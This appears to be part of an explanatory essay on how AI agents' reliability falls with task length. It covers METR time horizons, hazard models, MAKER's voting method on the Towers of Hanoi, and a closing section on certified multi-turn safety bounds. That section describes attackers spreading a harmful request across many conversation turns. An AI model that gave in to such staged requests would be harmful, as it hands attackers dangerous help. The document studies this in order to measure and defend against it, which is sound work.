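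The choice of curve matters even more for high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. A developer who needs 99% reliability can't tell from these data which horizon is right.

### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

A mixture of tasks with different constant hazards also produces a low ratio, so a low ratio doesn't show that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Averaged over all tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time at 28 minutes and 50% of the time at 4 hours 46 minutes. These figures almost exactly match those for Opus 4.5, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

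The apparent hazard falls because the hard tasks drop out of the successes first. Among two-hour tasks, nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, and on those the agent fails slowly. Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. (Shared difficulty makes separate components fail together for a similar reason.)

Several analyses confirm that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated each task's difficulty from how all the models did on it. For one recent model, which a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. On tasks picked at random it was about 5 minutes, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

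Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's figure was lower because it included tasks whose human completion times were only estimates. The dispute shows that 80% horizons are very uncertain given the available data, but both sides agree that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

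Human time can also be a poor measure of how many opportunities for failure a task contains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily again. If the hazard were constant per minute of human time, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of thirty-minute ones.

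### Does the risk fall within a task?

Running an agent several times on the same task can help distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of hard and easy tasks. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ. Two independent runs on a task of length t both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same hazard that is twice as long. So if an agent completes 60% of two-hour tasks in a single run, two runs should both succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks. This holds for any mixture of hazards that is the same at both lengths.

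If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour adds less risk than the first. The chance that two one-hour runs both succeed then equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves this and applies it to METR's records of individual runs. For the leading models, the matching task was typically only about 1.3 times as long in the original data and 1.4 times in the newer data, instead of twice. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how often four runs all succeed. A constant hazard would make the 50% horizon four times shorter for four successes than for one, but on average it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

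These results are evidence against a falling hazard. Zhao tried many ways of selecting and weighting the tasks and never found a model whose hazard clearly fell. For five leading models in the original data, the results favour a hazard that rises over at least part of the range. Hamilton's values of κ below 1 are compatible with this. Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks can produce a curve with κ below 1 even when the hazard rises within every task.

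The evidence that the hazard rises is much weaker than the evidence that the single-run curve can't settle the question. If runs launched together share a fault, such as a broken server, they fail together and the hazard seems to rise, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. The result held for all five leading models in the original data. In the newer data, it held for only three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

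Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If the fitted success rates were right and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This suggests that an agent's failures come less from accidents that could happen at any minute than from tasks, or parts of tasks, that it can't do.

METR's data can't show what happens inside a run, because no task appears at two lengths. A three-hour task involves different work from a one-hour task, not just more of it. To find out whether later steps are riskier, an experimenter has to keep the steps equally hard.

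### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To test execution alone, they gave the model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn, it received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The last turn is no harder than the first, except that the total and the conversation have grown.

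If every step had the same accuracy p and the model never corrected itself, it would have an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point in step accuracy can therefore make a run ten times longer, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

The accuracy fell as the run went on, even for models that made almost no mistakes on a single turn. Length alone could have caused this, since a longer conversation is harder to read. Sinha and colleagues therefore kept the length fixed, wrote the earlier turns themselves, and varied how many of the answers in them were wrong. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Larger models could complete longer runs, but size alone didn't remove this effect.

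Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before each answer, largely avoided the effect and could carry out many more steps in a single turn.

Past mistakes don't lower the chance of a perfect run, because a perfect run contains none. But after the first mistake, further ones become more likely, so the total number of mistakes can grow faster than in proportion to the run's length, as in imitation learning. Past mistakes also make recovery less likely. If mistakes in the record halve the 10% correction rate in the earlier example and double the 1% error rate, the work is right only 71% of the time in a long run instead of 91%.

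An agent's developer can limit the damage from old mistakes by keeping them out of the model's context, for example by starting each step with a fresh prompt that contains only the current state of the work.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Even a model that is right 99.99% of the time would have a probability of only about e⁻¹⁰⁰ of making a million correct moves in a row.

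Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

- Each call to the model decides a single move, and its prompt contains only the current position and what the model needs to choose the next move.
- The system samples answers for that move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
- It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model has become confused.

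The voting rule's error rate falls exponentially as k rises. Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong move, independently each time. The right move then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), the same as a gambler's chance of winning k pounds before losing k.

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead required (k) | Chance of a million correct moves |
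|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 36% |
| 99% | 4 | 99% |
| 90% | 8 | 98% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a model that is 90% accurate, each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about nine, which allows a run about nine times longer at the same overall reliability. The product rule still applies to the moves chosen by vote, but MAKER avoids the exponential decay by making each factor extremely close to 1. The number of votes needed per step rises slowly with the length of the run.

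Voting works only if the steps are small. If each vote covered 69 moves at 99% accuracy per move, the right sequence would get only about half of the votes. Correct answers also have to match, so that the system can count them as votes for the same option.

Voting helps only if the model's errors at a step vary from one answer to the next. Suppose that in one of the million positions, the model picks the right move only 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%. If voting stops when one move leads by eight votes, the right move wins there only 4% of the time, so the whole run almost certainly fails. MAKER therefore needs the right move to be the model's most likely answer in every position, which an average accuracy of 99.99% doesn't guarantee.

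The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide into steps. A short rule gives the next move in every position, and the position itself contains everything the model needs to know about earlier moves. A program can check every move exactly, so the experimenters could confirm there were no errors. Few tasks in METR's suite divide so neatly. In software work, deciding what the steps should be is often the hardest part, and two correct pieces of code may have almost no lines in common.

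*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) counts MAKER's result as support for its theory that agents can keep errors near zero by breaking up a task and checking each other's work, but notes that the theory covers deterministic checks, while MAKER relies on repeated sampling. The experiment shows that a million steps is possible when the developer supplies the decomposition, but leaves open whether agents can find one themselves.

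### When exponential decay can't be ruled out

Long conversations raise the same problem for safety, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over many turns and the system is safe only if every reply is. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe for k turns against any attack within a set limit.

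Let p be the lowest probability of a safe reply in any safe state of the conversation, against the worst permitted message. Because p is a lower bound for every safe state, the probability of k safe replies in a row is at least pᵏ, even if the replies are not independent. If p is 95%, the guaranteed probability that every reply is safe is about 60% over 10 turns and 8% over 50. A developer who needs that probability to be at least 90% can certify only two turns.

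They prove in Theorem 3.10 that no better limit than pᵏ exists without further assumptions about the system. In the proof's example, the conversation jumps after each turn to a new state chosen at random, which is safe with probability p regardless of what came before or what the attacker wrote. The turns are independent, so the probability of k safe turns is exactly pᵏ.

No real model works like this. But a developer who knows only the worst success rate for one turn can't certify anything better than exponential decay, because the system might be one that decays that way. The theorem doesn't imply that real conversations decay exponentially.

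Liu and colleagues' own assumptions don't remove the decay either. They define "safety persistence" as a probability of at least β that a reply is safe and also keeps most of the conversation's distance from unsafe states. This gives a limit of βᵏ, which they say improves on pᵏ when β is larger than p. But by their definitions, β can't be larger than p. Every reply that meets both conditions is safe, so if such replies have probability at least β in every safe state, p is at least β too. The limit could appear to improve only if the developer's estimate of p was too low.

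Their other assumption is more useful. It divides conversations into types, with high safety within a type and lower safety when the conversation moves between types. In their example, p is 90%, replies within a type are safe at least 98% of the time, and moves between types are safe at least 70% of the time. For 20 turns with three such moves, the limit rises from 12% to 24%. It still falls exponentially with the number of turns, but more slowly.

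A model can't take back harmful instructions it has already given an attacker, so recovery doesn't help here as it could in a long calculation, where an agent that notices a wrong total can correct it before anyone uses the answer. To rule out exponential decay in the chance that a conversation stays safe, a developer would have to show that the risk per turn keeps falling towards zero, but an attacker who learns from each reply is likely to raise that risk.
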